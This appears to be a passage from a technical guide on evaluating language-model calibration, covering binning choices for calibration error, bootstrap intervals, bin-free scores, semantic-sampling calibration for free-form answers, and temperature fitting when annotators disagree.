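Using fewer bins reduces noise but can hide real errors. Suppose a model is 91% confident on half its answers and 99% confident on the other half, but gets 99% of the first half right and 91% of the second. A single bin from 0.9 to 1.0 then shows no error. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) states that, with unlimited data, the binned error is never larger than the true error. On a finite test set, noise pushes the estimate up and binning pushes it down, so the estimate can be too high or too low.

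Equal-width bins work poorly for aligned models because most answers land in the top bin. Rafe and Das found that Gemma-4-31B gave its top option a probability of at least 0.999 on 96% of CLINC-150 decisions. When nearly all answers share one bin, the measured calibration error is little more than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. Bins that each hold the same number of answers divide the crowded region more finely, and Roelofs and colleagues found that they give less biased estimates of the error.

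Roelofs and colleagues also propose choosing the number of bins automatically, by adding equal-sized bins for as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. They used this measure and the usual one, with 15 equal-width bins, to choose among three ways of recalibrating ten image classifiers. The usual measure matched their best estimate of the true ranking for 3 of the 10 classifiers, and the new one for 7. The method assumes that higher confidence means higher accuracy, which may not hold for a language model on an unfamiliar dataset. One precaution is to compute the calibration error with 10 and with 20 equal-sized bins and distrust any ranking that changes.

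### Intervals

A bootstrap interval shows how much a result depends on the particular test questions. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) describes the usual method, which is to draw a new test set of the same size from the old one with replacement, compute the metric, repeat this many times, and take the middle 95% of the values. An imported temperature stays fixed because it is part of the system under test. A temperature fitted by cross-validation on the target has to be refitted on every draw, or the interval leaves out the uncertainty from fitting it. Rafe and Das refit theirs 1,000 times. They also resample whole cases instead of single questions, because several of their questions concern the same case.

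For conf-ECE itself, the bootstrap works poorly when the true error is small, because each draw adds more noise to the noise already in the test. For the perfectly calibrated model with 300 questions, the draws would average about 0.08, further from the true value of zero than the original estimate of 0.06. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) confirmed in simulations that, for models with small errors, bootstrap intervals contain the true error much less often than they should. The paper gives a valid interval for a version of the error that squares the gaps, and this interval worked with as few as 100 examples.

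When comparing two methods, one should compute both errors on the same draw and take the difference. This removes the variation caused by some draws being easier than others. For CALM's free-form test, this comparison would require the individual answers.

Bootstrapping over questions does not account for randomness in training. On 2,000 questions, the conf-ECE of a calibrated model varies by only about 0.005 from one test set to another, but CALM's error on Mistral had a standard deviation of 0.121 across three training runs. Testing a trained method therefore requires several training runs, with the temperatures in step 6 refitted for each.

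### Checks that need no bins

The negative log-likelihood and the Brier score are averages over questions, so they need no bins and do not have the upward bias of conf-ECE. Extreme mistakes affect the negative log-likelihood more. A wrong answer given with 99.99% confidence adds 9.2 to its sum, and one such answer can dominate the total on a small test. The Brier score for the top answer is at most 1 per question.

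The Brier score and log-likelihood loss also reward accuracy, so a trained model that answers more questions correctly can have a better Brier score than the original even if it is worse calibrated. To isolate calibration, one can refit the temperature on the target domain and measure how much the log-likelihood loss falls. In the invented table, refitting on law lowers the loss from 0.80 to 0.65 for the model that fails, and from 0.68 to 0.65 for the one that passes. Once the history temperature is applied, refitting on law barely lowers the passing model's loss.

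Good accuracy and good calibration do not guarantee that a model's confidence is useful. Suppose two models are both right 70% of the time. The first has 70% confidence in every answer. The second has 95% confidence in half of its answers and 45% in the other half, and its accuracy in each half matches its confidence.

| | Constant confidence | Varying confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
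| conf-ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Right answer ranked above wrong one | 50% | 80% |

The last row is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. Only the second model's confidence can help someone decide which answers to check. A training method that lowers confidence could turn the second model into the first without changing conf-ECE, so a test should report this chance before and after training.

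The table of calibration results should also include accuracy, because a model can have low calibration error and still get almost every answer wrong. Rafe and Das tested a small decision model, the multilingual version of Laya, on CLINC-150, where the list of 150 options was too long for it to process. It got 0.5% of the requests right. Its calibration error was 0.031, lower than Kev-9B's at any temperature they tried, because its confidence was as low as its accuracy.

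Another measure is the share of decisions a program could accept automatically while keeping errors among them to 5%. For Kev-9B, that share was 61% on CLINC-150 and almost zero on the social-science tasks. Refitting the temperature removes most of the model's calibration error on those tasks, but it cannot make the model's confidence scores good at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Written answers

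*A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes Sem-ECE for written answers, which have no short list of options to bin. CALM's free-form result uses this measure. A second language model groups sampled answers by meaning. The largest group gives the model's answer, and its share of the samples is the confidence. The rest of the calculation is the same as for conf-ECE.

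Using the same samples to choose the answer and to measure its share inflates the confidence. Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time. In 20 samples, the split will rarely be exactly 10 to 10, and the more common answer will make up 59% of the samples on average. Wang and colleagues therefore offer a second version, which chooses the answer from one batch of samples and measures its share in another. In this example, that gives 50% on average.

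The second version has a smaller bias in the other direction. When one answer is slightly more common, the first batch sometimes picks the less common one, which makes the measured share too low. For an overconfident model, lower confidence also means a lower calibration error, so a lower Sem-ECE does not prove that the second version is more accurate. According to the theory, the second version is closer to the true value only when the two leading answers are nearly tied. With 20 samples and almost all the probability on two answers, the lead must be below about 14 percentage points. With a large lead, the two versions agree.

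The number of samples also limits precision. If a model gives an answer 70% of the time, its share in 20 samples will typically be between 60% and 80%. Only taking more samples per question reduces this error; adding more questions does not. Splitting one answer into two groups by mistake also lowers the confidence, and merging two different answers raises it.

The sampling temperature changes this kind of confidence, as the Paris and Lyon example showed. Wang and colleagues define it for a fixed prompt and fixed sampling settings. Suppose a model chooses between two one-word answers with probabilities of 70% and 30%, and its more common answer is right on 70% of such questions. At a sampling temperature of 1, the model is perfectly calibrated. At 0.5 it is overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.14, and at 2 it is underconfident, with an error of 0.10.

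Two Sem-ECE results are therefore comparable only if they use the same sampling temperature. For the same reason, the whole transfer test also works for written answers, with sampling temperature as the fitted parameter.

### When annotators disagree

All of these measures assume that every question has one right answer. But people may split 60 to 40 on whether a message is polite, and a user may want the model's probabilities to reflect that. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) found that a temperature fitted on single labels left models too confident to match such splits.

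The experiments used small image classifiers and three versions of BERT, a family of language models with at most 340 million parameters. The image data had about 51 human labels per picture. The language data, ChaosNLI, had 100 judgements per example on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Dogah fitted one temperature on ordinary single labels and another on the full distributions of human labels, then compared the predictions from each with the human distributions for new examples.

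The second temperature was 1.26 to 3.48 times as high as the first in all nine combinations of model and data. With the single-label temperature, the Brier score was worse by about 0.003 on average for images and 0.079 for language. Isotonic regression left similar gaps.

Part of the language result is probably an ordinary failure to transfer. Dogah fitted the single-label temperature on a separate validation set and the other temperature on half of the ChaosNLI examples, which their creators collected to expose ambiguity. If the kind of label were the only difference, the single-label temperature should at least be better calibrated against the majority answers. It was in only one of the six language combinations. For BERT-large on one half of ChaosNLI, the calibration error against majority answers was 0.155 with the single-label temperature and 0.060 with the other. Fitting both temperatures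 on the same examples would separate the effect of the kind of label from the effect of changing the examples.

In principle, the labels can affect the fitted temperature, but the cause is majority voting rather than having one label per example. Suppose that on every question 60% of annotators choose A, and the model also chooses A. Majority labels make the model right every time, so the fitted temperature falls towards zero and the model's confidence rises towards 100%. If each label instead comes from one randomly chosen annotator, the model is right 60% of the time and the fitted temperature gives 60% confidence. On average, these labels give the same loss as the full distribution of annotators' answers. A developer who can collect only one judgement per example can therefore still fit the right temperature, as long as nobody has removed the examples on which people disagree.
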